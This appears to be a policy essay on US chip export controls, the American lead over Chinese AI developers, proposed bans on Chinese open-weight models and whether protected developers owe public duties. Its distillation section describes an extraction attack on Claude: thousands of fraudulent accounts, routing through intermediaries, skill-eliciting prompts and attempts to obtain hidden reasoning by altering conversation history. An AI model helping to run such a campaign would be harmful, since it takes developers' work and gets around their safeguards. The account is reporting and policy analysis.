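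An evaluator can express a lead in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. If a Chinese model scores 70 in July, and the first American model to score 70 came out in January, the lead is six months. The result depends on the tests. A Chinese developer may be nearly level on science questions and a year behind on long programming tasks, and one that trains its model for well-known tests will look closer than it is. These comparisons also usually cover only released models, while American developers may be using better ones internally.

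Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, thinks it is growing from between three and six months to nine (*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026). Neither ties his figure to particular tests, so these are informed opinions rather than measurements. Both put the lead at less than a year.

Kimi K3 is the main evidence that the American lead might be shorter. The Wallstreetcn article describes the model as close overall to the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and ahead of them on some tests. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, but parameter count doesn't measure performance. A model can match the leaders on several tests and still be months behind, especially when the tests have become too easy to separate the best models. The White House has also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If that is true, K3's performance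 partly reflects American research.

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on the period. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that it shrank during three years of increasingly strict controls, until several Chinese model families were at or near the frontier. Parekh describes the following autumn, when Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at about the same time. Both accounts could be right, but Parekh was writing ten days after the remote-access rule took effect, too soon for the rule to have made Chinese models worse. If the lead had grown by then, better American models or earlier shortages are more likely causes.

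### Customers

Chinese models have done better with users than a lag of six to nine months would suggest. OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many models through one account, and it measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

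Other shares calculated from the same service can be very different without anyone having made a mistake. Some cover only the top models, while others cover all models. If the top models handle 60 percent of all tokens, the Chinese models among them would have about 37 percent of total traffic, and less popular Chinese models would add to that. Shares also vary with the period measured, since a popular launch or a free trial can change a week's figures. Analysts may also disagree about how to classify an American company's model that is built on a Chinese one.

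Chinese models' share of tokens can also be much larger than their share of revenue. If they handle 61 percent of tokens at a tenth of the American price, they bring in only about 14 percent of the revenue. American developers could therefore still earn most of the revenue after losing most of the traffic.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical of businesses in general. The figures leave out businesses that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through their usual cloud company, as well as people who use chatbot apps, which probably makes American models look less popular than they are. But they also leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, which has the opposite effect. The 61 percent is good evidence that many programmers are happy to use Chinese models when switching is easy, but it doesn't reliably measure Chinese companies' share of the world's AI business.

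There are other signs of adoption outside China. Singapore's national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and so is a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June 2026. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure that gives the United States its advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

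### Whether the controls have backfired

Graylin and Rosenwasser think that denying chips to China may have helped its developers. They say the shortage forced Chinese companies to build cheaper models and a self-sufficient set of technologies, and then to give the models away. They also note that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying H200s, which were better than the Chinese chips available to them. They infer that China is putting its domestic chip industry first, because a country trying only to maximize the ability of its models would have taken the better chip.

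Part of this is plausible, because a company short of compute has a strong reason to use it efficiently, and one that cannot serve many customers itself loses less by publishing its model.

But the gap shrinking while the controls were in force doesn't show that the controls caused it to shrink. Chinese developers also had access to smuggled and rented American chips in those years, and nearly all of them trained on American hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. It adds that American controls on chipmaking equipment make Chinese chips more expensive to mass-produce. The self-sufficient industry that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe mostly doesn't exist yet, so it can't explain much of the progress Chinese models have already made.

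The other side argues that Chinese developers would be further ahead if they had been able to buy more chips. According to the Institute for Progress, if the United States let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, Chinese laboratories could have supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. It estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. That extra cost is small compared with paying a smuggler five times the American price.

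This calculation shows only what Chinese developers could buy, not what they would do with it. They would need money and electricity, and Beijing would have to allow the purchases, which it has been reluctant to do with the H200. The calculation also doesn't cover the long run. Sales of the B30A might speed up Chinese models for two years and slow Huawei for ten, in which case both sides would be partly right.

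Comparing Chinese developers with each other would give better evidence. If those with the most access to American chips have improved fastest, compute was limiting the rest, and the controls have probably slowed China down. If developers with few chips have kept up by finding more efficient methods, and have found them faster than American developers did, the backfire argument is stronger. The comparison should exclude gains from distillation, which can make a developer with few chips look more inventive than it is.

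The November rule may also provide a test of the controls. If it cuts off much of the rented compute, and new Chinese models then fall further behind, the controls work largely as their supporters say. If the gap stays the same while Chinese developers successfully move their training to Huawei chips, Graylin and Rosenwasser will have a much stronger case. It would take at least a year to tell, because a model that comes out in early 2027 may have been trained on chips rented before the rule existed.

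### Which firms are still protected

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably benefit most from the controls in selling the best closed models for difficult work. Customers for these models have a reason to pay for a lead of six to nine months, and Chinese competitors short of chips will struggle to serve them at scale. But the controls account for only some of that lead. American laboratories also have more revenue, and Wang notes that they attract many researchers from China, partly by offering them more compute. None of the estimates separates these causes, so there is no reliable figure for how many months or dollars a developer gains from export controls.

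American developers of open-weight models had more to gain from holding back cheap Chinese competitors, but export controls have protected them the least because those competitors are already popular.

The November rule gives American cloud companies a different kind of advantage. In the five countries where chips now need a license, Microsoft can use the exemption for American companies, while Nscale has to apply for a license. This protects Microsoft more from British and Singaporean competitors than from Chinese ones. Microsoft's suppliers would still need a license if Microsoft wanted to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies in those countries.

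How long the protection lasts depends on enforcement, which has been inconsistent. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle course more likely than strict enforcement or trading the controls away in negotiations with China. An early sign will come in mid-February 2027, when the 90 days run out for data centers that already serve Chinese companies and BIS has to decide whether to license them or cut off their chip supply.

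## What more the developers have asked for

Frontier developers have asked the government for further protection through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. These measures would deny foreign companies American hardware and the answers of American models. Limits on Chinese models in the American market would instead be ordinary import protection, because they would stop Americans from using a foreign product. Anthropic has openly asked for the first two measures but denies wanting a ban on Chinese models. In July 2026 the industry argued over whether such a ban was coming and who was behind it.

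### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

The fullest list of requests is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. Anthropic wanted the United States to turn a lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asked the government to:

- close the gaps that allow smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and sales of chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement
- punish distillation, possibly with a law stating that it is illegal, and help developers share information about it with each other and the government
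- keep promoting American chips and models abroad

Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories have the talent to catch up but lack the chips. It also answered the claim that a chip shortage makes Chinese developers more inventive, saying that finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, which require chips.

Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. But a longer lead over China would not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from putting the same pressure on each other.

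The government has since moved toward Anthropic on chips with the November remote-access rule, and the defense bill would go further.

The May paper did not ask for limits on Chinese models in the United States, but OpenAI had come closer to doing so in March 2025. In its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that the countries with the freest access to American AI ban Chinese-made models that posed privacy and security risks, including the theft of intellectual property.

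### Distillation through fake accounts

Distillation is often legitimate. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. American developers complain that Chinese companies distill their models without permission and on a huge scale.

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to copy their skills has to hide its location. It opens thousands of accounts with false details and connects through intermediary computers. Its software then sends prompts that draw out particular skills, such as programming, and stores the answers. The developer trains its own model on these answers, adjusting the parameters to make similar answers more likely.

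Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

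That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily send. A limit on each customer's use would do little to stop such a campaign, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts.

The copied answers also can't replace all of training. If each were 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba would have collected about 29 billion tokens, while developers use trillions in the first stage of training a large model. The answers are more useful later, when a developer teaches reasoning or coding to a model that already has broad knowledge.

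The figures come from Anthropic, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation. But the government has made similar charges. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the government had information about foreign distillation campaigns. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation tactics (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). It is hard to know how independent the government's evidence is, because the developers see most of the traffic.

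### Why existing law does not reach it

Export controls cover sending or releasing an item, but in distillation the American model stays on its developer's servers. The customer sends a question through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, and receives text. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said in Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026), "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." Renting a chip abroad raised a similar problem, since the chip didn't move either.

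The main federal laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are also probably insufficient against extraction on this scale, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, says trade secret law is difficult to apply because distillers get the same kind of answers as legitimate users. It thinks the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but it saw no evidence that they had.

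Anthropic has since alleged that distillers were trying to extract reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried to make this harder in October 2026 by stopping users from altering the history of a conversation. If the attempts succeeded, the trade-secret argument would be stronger.

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, the bill would order an assessment of distillation attacks and create a public list of attackers. It would also authorize the government to sanction attackers and add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies. A bipartisan bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance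 on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

No law or rule aimed at distillation itself appears to have followed by early December. The November rule does not cover queries to a model, and the Remote Access Security Act was still a bill.

Treating every query as an export might not suit the developers, because they could then need permission to serve ordinary customers abroad. After the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, instead urged Congress to penalize China through "export controls on advanced American compute", Osmonbekov reports. Those controls would not restrict Anthropic's own sales, and they would weaken even Chinese competitors that had copied nothing, unless Congress limited the penalty to the companies responsible.

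### The proposed ban on Chinese open-weight models

The July dispute began after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that some officials wanted measures that could amount to a ban. Officials had considered several in 2025, including Entity List designations for Chinese laboratories and an order making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had blocked them, but some had since left.

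An Entity List designation would not necessarily keep a company's model out of the United States, because it restricts what Americans can send to the company, not what they can download from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, noted that the Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list and that its newest model is publicly available. Officials discussed two measures that could do much more to keep such models out: sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers.

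Kratsios then accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, an Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The action against distillation that Anthropic had requested could therefore have led to limits on Chinese models, which Anthropic said it did not want.

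On July 24 Jensen Huang promoted Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against restricting open models. Its first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that open models lower costs, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and let outside researchers find flaws. They admitted that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but said prohibition was not the answer. They also asked policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction and to use targeted measures against the latter.

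Many of the signatories had something to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to run them on, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Perplexity, an AI search company, and DoorDash, a delivery company, both use Chinese models. DoorDash signed the longer version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put OpenAI and Anthropic on the same side against advocates of broad access. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" and made clear, without saying so directly, that he did not support a ban (Fortune, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay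 available*).

Signing the letter may not have been much of a change for OpenAI. It doesn't mention China or commit signatories to publishing any of their own models. A company could sign it and still favor penalties for Moonshot.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing a defense would take years. He wanted mandatory safety testing to settle such questions for both open and closed models.

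The administration backed off, at least for a time. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the administration turned instead to making American models more competitive. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had placed no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations.

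In November officials considered a milder measure that would require American companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to disclose that use, while American developers might gain customers from Chinese competitors without taking on any new duty.

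### The charge of regulatory capture

On July 19, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation toward their own interests at the public's expense. He wrote that the laboratories, already a duopoly in revenue from models, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" (Axios). A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies came to it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

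The New York Times investigation also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both planned to go public, so they had a lot of money at stake. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture scheme" through its demands against Chinese firms.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that a ban would not address the dangers he worried about. He was most afraid that an authoritarian government would build a more powerful model than any American one and use it for war or repression. It could do so in secret, whether or not American businesses used its models. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse an open model, but they would be unlikely to obey a rule written for legitimate businesses.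 Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

This is a good argument against a ban, and it would be odd to publish it if Anthropic were counting on a ban. But the reported pressure was for "restrictions", which may mean something less than a ban, such as sanctions on companies accused of distillation. Amodei's denial and the Times report could therefore both be accurate. The reports also rely on unnamed officials, and some of the people making the charge have their own interests or policies to defend.

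In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to the very high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Those tariffs protect American carmakers from cheaper competitors, and he thinks the government might want to do the same for AI companies. He prefers a cooperative system in which auditors would test every model, whatever its origin, for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Cloud companies and download sites would have to check that foreign open models had passed before hosting them.

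The comparison is right about who would pay for a ban on Chinese models. Chip controls help American model developers partly at the expense of chip sellers, but a ban would help them at the expense of their own potential customers. Suppose an American company spends $100,000 a month running a Chinese model, and the cheapest suitable American model would cost $300,000 a month. If the work is worth $500,000 a month to the company, it would switch and pay $200,000 more. If the work is worth only $200,000 a month, the company would give it up and lose a net benefit of $100,000, and no American developer would gain a customer.

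AI models differ from cars in two ways. First, a downloaded model has no import price to tax, and anyone can copy or rename it, so a ban would be harder to enforce than a tariff on cars. Second, if a Chinese developer built its model from stolen American work, excluding it would be more like stopping counterfeit goods at the border. That argument would justify excluding that model, but not every model from China.

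### Who gains and who is bound

Companies' motives are hard to establish, so the table compares the effects of their requests. It shows whether each request would help an American developer even if the security reason for it were false, and whether it would also restrict that developer.

| Request | Helps the developer anyway? | Binds the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Yes, through weaker rivals and possibly cheaper chips | Very little, unless it supplies chips or computing power abroad |
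| Action against distillation | Yes, by making its models harder to copy | Somewhat, if the law also covers American companies |
| Limits on Chinese models in the United States | Yes, by removing cheaper competitors | No, unless it uses those models itself |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | Yes, through more sales | No |
| Mandatory testing of all capable models | Possibly, if rivals find it harder to pass | Yes |

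A request can benefit the company making it and still be justified. Self-interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. There is plenty of such evidence for chip controls, which many in both parties support on security grounds, whatever they think of Anthropic.

The case is more mixed for distillation. By Amodei's own account, distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones but not past them, so it can't by itself produce the superior authoritarian model he fears most. But it can produce a cheaper, nearly equal competitor. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told Osmonbekov that investors would mainly see the Alibaba campaign as a threat to Anthropic's future profits.

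A model that is months behind American models can still be dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected partners five months earlier because of what it could do. The finding doesn't establish how Zhipu achieved this, though the committee believes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

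The wording of a law against distillation would determine how much it restricts American developers. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants changes to the House bill so it does not discourage legitimate research. A broad prohibition could also prevent a startup from learning from a larger competitor's model, which would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from American rivals as well as Chinese ones. The developers' claim to own what others learn from their models is somewhat awkward, because they trained those models on other people's writing. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

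Of the developers' requests, mandatory testing is the least open to the charge of regulatory capture, since Anthropic would have to submit its own models. It could still favor closed developers if regulators judged that an open model's safeguards were too easy to remove. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, which would spare most small competitors. He proposed testing to make AI safer, not in return for the chip controls and action on distillation that he also wanted.

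## Whether protection creates a duty

Amodei wants the government to test American models because they might be dangerous, and that reason would apply even if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted. Another view is that the protection itself gives the public a claim on the developers. The four main arguments for this view concern the value of what developers receive, the competition they avoid, the time they gain over China, and the purpose of the controls.

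Few people have made these arguments about export controls specifically. Most of the reasoning comes from debates over subsidies, antitrust law and safety regulation, and it is hard to apply where the government gives the developer nothing directly. It is also easier to show that the government may ask a developer for something than to show that the developer would wrong the public by refusing.

### The theory of conditional support

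*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) describes a condition as a change in behavior that a company makes in return for a government benefit, such as a grant, a loan, a tax break or lighter regulation. The change has to go beyond what the benefit would bring about anyway. For example, if a government pays companies to export, an increase in exports is only a response to the payment, but a requirement that they also train their workers is a condition.

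Governments mostly use conditions to make companies offer a product on fair terms, work toward a public goal, share their profits or reinvest them. Disclosure is not on this list, though a government needs information to check whether a company has met the conditions.

Mazzucato and Rodrik suggest two tests of a condition: whether the company did something it would not otherwise have done, and whether the result was worth the cost to the public. A rule requiring a developer to publish a safety policy it already publishes would fail the first test.

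The theory draws heavily on South Korea's experience. In the 1960s its government gave companies cheap credit and tax breaks if they met export targets. The economist Alice Amsden called this arrangement reciprocity and thought industrial policy needed this kind of state discipline over companies to succeed. Export targets were a good test because foreign customers had no reason to buy bad products as a favor to the Korean government.

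In the 1970s South Korea favored heavy industry and chemicals, and their output rose by over 100 percent relative to other industries. But the policy also built up the chaebols, family-controlled conglomerates that became so large and close to the government that it sometimes had to rescue them. A government that makes deals with a few big companies can end up depending on them, which is a risk with three frontier developers.

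Vishnu Venugopalan reviewed Mazzucato and Rodrik's cases and concludes that conditions work when they are clear and the government monitors and enforces them. A German program that lent money for energy-efficient buildings had fixed, well-monitored requirements, and it brought the state about four euros for every euro invested. Italy's regional subsidies were well intended, but political favoritism and, in some cases, organized crime undermined them.

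It is uncertain how well any of this carries over to AI. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* notes that the successful examples come from East Asian countries that were catching up with richer ones. South Korea could set targets for ships and steel because other countries already made them. Nobody knows what a safe and very capable AI model looks like, so a detailed condition could easily require the wrong thing. Peter Reid describes newer programs that let companies choose among several ways to comply. These might suit AI better, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

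### Two American tests

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. Recipients may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and for ten years they may not significantly expand chip production in China. On large projects, they must also pay the government a share if their returns go well above an agreed threshold.

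By 2023 the program had attracted about $50 billion of investment, according to Mazzucato and Rodrik. This is weak evidence that the conditions worked, because the government was paying for factories, but it does suggest that the conditions didn't deter companies. A better test would be whether recipients built less in China than they otherwise would have, or ever paid the government any of their profits, and 2023 was too early to know. Mazzucato and Rodrik also found it unclear what would happen to a company that failed an audit, except under the rules on China.

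AT&T's 1956 consent decree has had much longer to show results. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T, which had a monopoly on most American telephone service, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. Under the settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents to other American companies for free and stay out of most businesses besides regulated communications. The economist Martin Watzinger and three colleagues later found that the free licenses led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but they found no effect within it, where AT&T still controlled the market.

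The decree made AT&T, a protected company, share something valuable. The public gained from this, but AT&T's own market did not become competitive. A duty on AI developers to share research or computing power might likewise help other fields without making it easier to compete with the developers. The Justice Department also had a lawsuit to bargain with, whereas refusing Nvidia a license gives the government no comparable leverage over Anthropic.

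### AI Now's criticism

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the government should first explain why AI deserves public support. In March 2024 it argued that the Biden administration's AI programs lacked a coherent idea of the public good and were based on the assumption that more AI meant progress. One example was the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers access to computing power. The plan included $2.25 billion for contracts with cloud providers. AI Now argued that this would subsidize a concentrated industry in the name of making AI more democratic.

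In 2025 the AI Now Institute extended the criticism to export controls. It counted them, along with subsidies and direct investment, among the measures that help dominant AI companies on the grounds that their success serves the nation. It also said the Trump administration had rolled back the conditions Biden set out. If AI Now is right, adding a small duty to the existing policy could do harm by making the protection look fair while leaving the companies as powerful as before.

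The criticism is more convincing about the research program than about chip controls. The government has a reason to keep chips from China that is unrelated to helping Anthropic, and doing so has upset some very large American companies. AI Now acknowledges this, calling the policy a double-edged sword for the industry because it closes off a huge market for companies such as Nvidia.

### A return for the public

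The simplest argument for a duty treats protection as something the public has paid for:

1. Export controls give American frontier developers an advantage that is worth money.
2. Other people bear the cost, including chip companies that lose sales and taxpayers who pay for enforcement.
3. A government that gives a company a valuable advantage at other people's expense may ask for something back.
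4. So the government may ask frontier developers for something back.

This argument is a reconstruction. The third premise comes from Mazzucato, who has long argued that a state which shares a company's risks should also share its rewards, though she has mainly had grants, loans and public research in mind. Drop Site News' *DeepSeek just proved Lina Khan right*, a polemical article from January 2025, comes closest to the whole argument. It describes a "social contract" under which a few people in the technology industry became very rich in exchange for keeping America ahead. In this account, the companies broke the contract by building monopolies and getting the government to keep American technology from China. But nobody signed such a contract, and the companies that make the chips fought the controls.

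A developer can object that it never asked for the benefit, which is a side effect of a security policy. If a navy clears pirates from a shipping lane, shipping companies make more money, but few people would say they owe the navy anything beyond their ordinary taxes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He argued that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to the scheme has no duty to give up a day to run it. A profitable developer also already returns part of its gain through the 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits.

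Anthropic can't easily use this defense, since it publicly asked for tighter controls. Google could, because it had taken no public position on the GAIN AI Act when Microsoft backed it. But basing a duty on who lobbied would be perverse. Anthropic would owe more than Google because it argued openly, and companies would learn to leave such requests to trade associations.

Governments often charge people for benefits they never requested. When a city builds a railway station, it may put a special levy on nearby landowners whose property has risen in value. The landowners haven't broken any promise, and the city doesn't need their consent. By the same reasoning, the government may ask developers for something in return for protection, but developers aren't necessarily behaving badly if they don't volunteer it.

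It is harder for the return argument to show how much the developers owe. No one has worked out how much of their success is due to export controls, so they could reasonably ask what they are paying for. Nvidia's shareholders could also point out that they bore much of the cost and have a better claim to repayment than the public does. The argument therefore supports a light duty, such as disclosure, better than a large payment, because a light duty would be fair even if the protection turned out to be small.

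### Replacing foreign competition

Protection may also make companies complacent:

1. Competition pushes companies to improve their products, keep prices down and back up their claims.
2. Export controls weaken the foreign competitors of American developers.
3. A government that weakens competition should put another check in its place.
4. So the government should give the protected developers public duties.

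Much of this comes from *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a speech Khan gave as head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. She warned against "national champions", companies that a government shields because it thinks they will help the country compete. Her main example was Boeing, which in 1997 bought McDonnell Douglas, the only other American maker of commercial airliners. Khan said the merger allowed Boeing to innovate less and let quality fall, and that Boeing consistently spent less on research than its European rival, Airbus. China also gained influence in Washington, because it could make its orders for Boeing planes depend on American policy.

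Khan's remedy was more competition. She credited the government's antitrust suits against IBM and AT&T with helping create the personal computer and modern telecommunications. The idea that public duties can partly replace competition is closer to Amsden's view. South Korea disciplined its companies by making them compete abroad. Chip controls weaken foreign competitors, so an American developer that leads the world has passed an easier test than a Korean exporter did.

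But Boeing had no American competitor left, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete intensely with each other. Many programmers also use Chinese models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, a writer for AEI, a conservative think tank, took it as proof that newcomers could still challenge the largest technology companies. Khan took it as proof that those companies had grown weak. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes an article in which she wrote that they had "seemingly been challenged on the cheap" despite the ban on selling China advanced chips. Brookings adds that OpenAI and Anthropic also began as disruptive startups. All three accounts suggest that foreign developers could still compete to some extent after more than two years of chip controls.

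Someone who favors duties can reply that competition works best on things customers can see, such as price and the quality of answers. Customers can't tell whether a developer has protected its model from thieves or tested it properly, and a developer in a hurry to beat its competitors may do less of both. DeepSeek also gave outsiders a comparison they could use to question American companies' claims about the cost of AI. It published its methods and said that it had used about $5.5 million of computing power, though that figure left out the cost of its research. If controls make such comparisons rarer, disclosure could partly replace them.

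This reply is sound, but most of it has little to do with export controls. Customers would still be unable to judge a developer's safety testing if Chinese companies could buy every chip they wanted. Protection does remove a basis for comparison, though so far this effect seems small. If the government banned Chinese models from the American market, developers would lose competitors that their customers use now, and the case for replacing that competition with public duties would be much stronger.

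### Room for safety rules

Some supporters of safety regulation argue that America's lead makes it affordable:

1. American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, partly because of export controls.
2. A country that is ahead can accept some extra cost or delay without falling behind.
3. Reasonable safety rules would cost much less than the whole lead.
4. So the government can impose them without losing the lead.

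Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States and China are neck and neck, it will be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, and basically nothing will prevent it. In a later essay, he wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for both chip controls and transparency laws, and that neither was enough. He did not present the laws as something owed in exchange for the controls.

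In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what the main safety bills of the time would cost. He assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training the next generation of models might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

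People at AI companies told Alexander that the true figure was about ten times higher, or 1 percent, mostly because of staff, complexity and delay. He added another 1 percent for future demands, such as outside audits. If training costs 2 percent more, the same budget buys about 2 percent less training, so America's tenfold advantage falls to 10 divided by 1.02, or about 9.8.

The lead is smaller now. Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that America has about seven times as much compute, so the same calculation gives 7 divided by 1.02, or roughly 6.9. If safety rules added 10 percent to the cost of training, the ratio would still be about 6.4.

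It is more useful to know how much time this would take off the lead. If each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead, a 2 percent rise in costs removes about 1 percent of a lead based on a sevenfold compute advantage. Wang puts the lead at six to nine months. The law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) say in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that recent Chinese models trail by only a few months. The table compares these leads with the middle of Alexander's range and shows the effect of a rule that delays American progress by a month.

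| Lead over China | Time lost if training costs 2 percent more | Share of the lead lost to a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (tenfold compute) | 5 days | 6 percent |
| 9 months (sevenfold compute) | 3 days | 11 percent |
| 6 months (sevenfold compute) | 2 days | 17 percent |
| 3 months (sevenfold compute) | 1 day | 33 percent |

Alexander's conclusion about money therefore holds up well, but delay is a bigger problem than his calculation implies. If the lead is only three months, losing a month is serious, though the effect depends on what the rule delays. A developer can go on training its next model while someone tests the finished one, so a month's wait before release might reduce its sales but hardly affect the country's lead in capability. A month's wait before the developer could use the model in its own research would be more serious, because developers increasingly use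 AI to develop AI.

An American developer may answer that its lead over China does not protect it from American competitors. If Anthropic spends a month on extra tests, OpenAI and Google can overtake it in that month, however far behind DeepSeek is. This is true, and it is the best reason for a rule that covers all three American companies. None of them can safely give up part of the lead over China on its own, but they could do it together if the law made each of them wait.

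The argument still shows only that the country can bear the burden of safety rules. Whether the rules are worth having depends on how serious the danger is, and the argument doesn't show that developers have a duty to accept them in return for protection.

### Keeping models from thieves

The government may also defeat its own purpose if it guards the chips and leaves the models exposed:

1. The government restricts chip sales to keep China from having the most capable AI.
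2. A Chinese company that stole an American model would have that capability without needing the chips to train it.
3. Developers don't spend enough on preventing theft when the choice is theirs.
4. So the government should require them to spend more.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued most of this in its 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. It said that developers were racing each other, and that one that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers might fall behind. But it wanted to attach the security requirements to a different benefit. The government would speed up permits for very large data centers and help finance power plants, and companies would have to secure the data centers in return. Applying the same reasoning to export controls goes beyond what IFP proposed.

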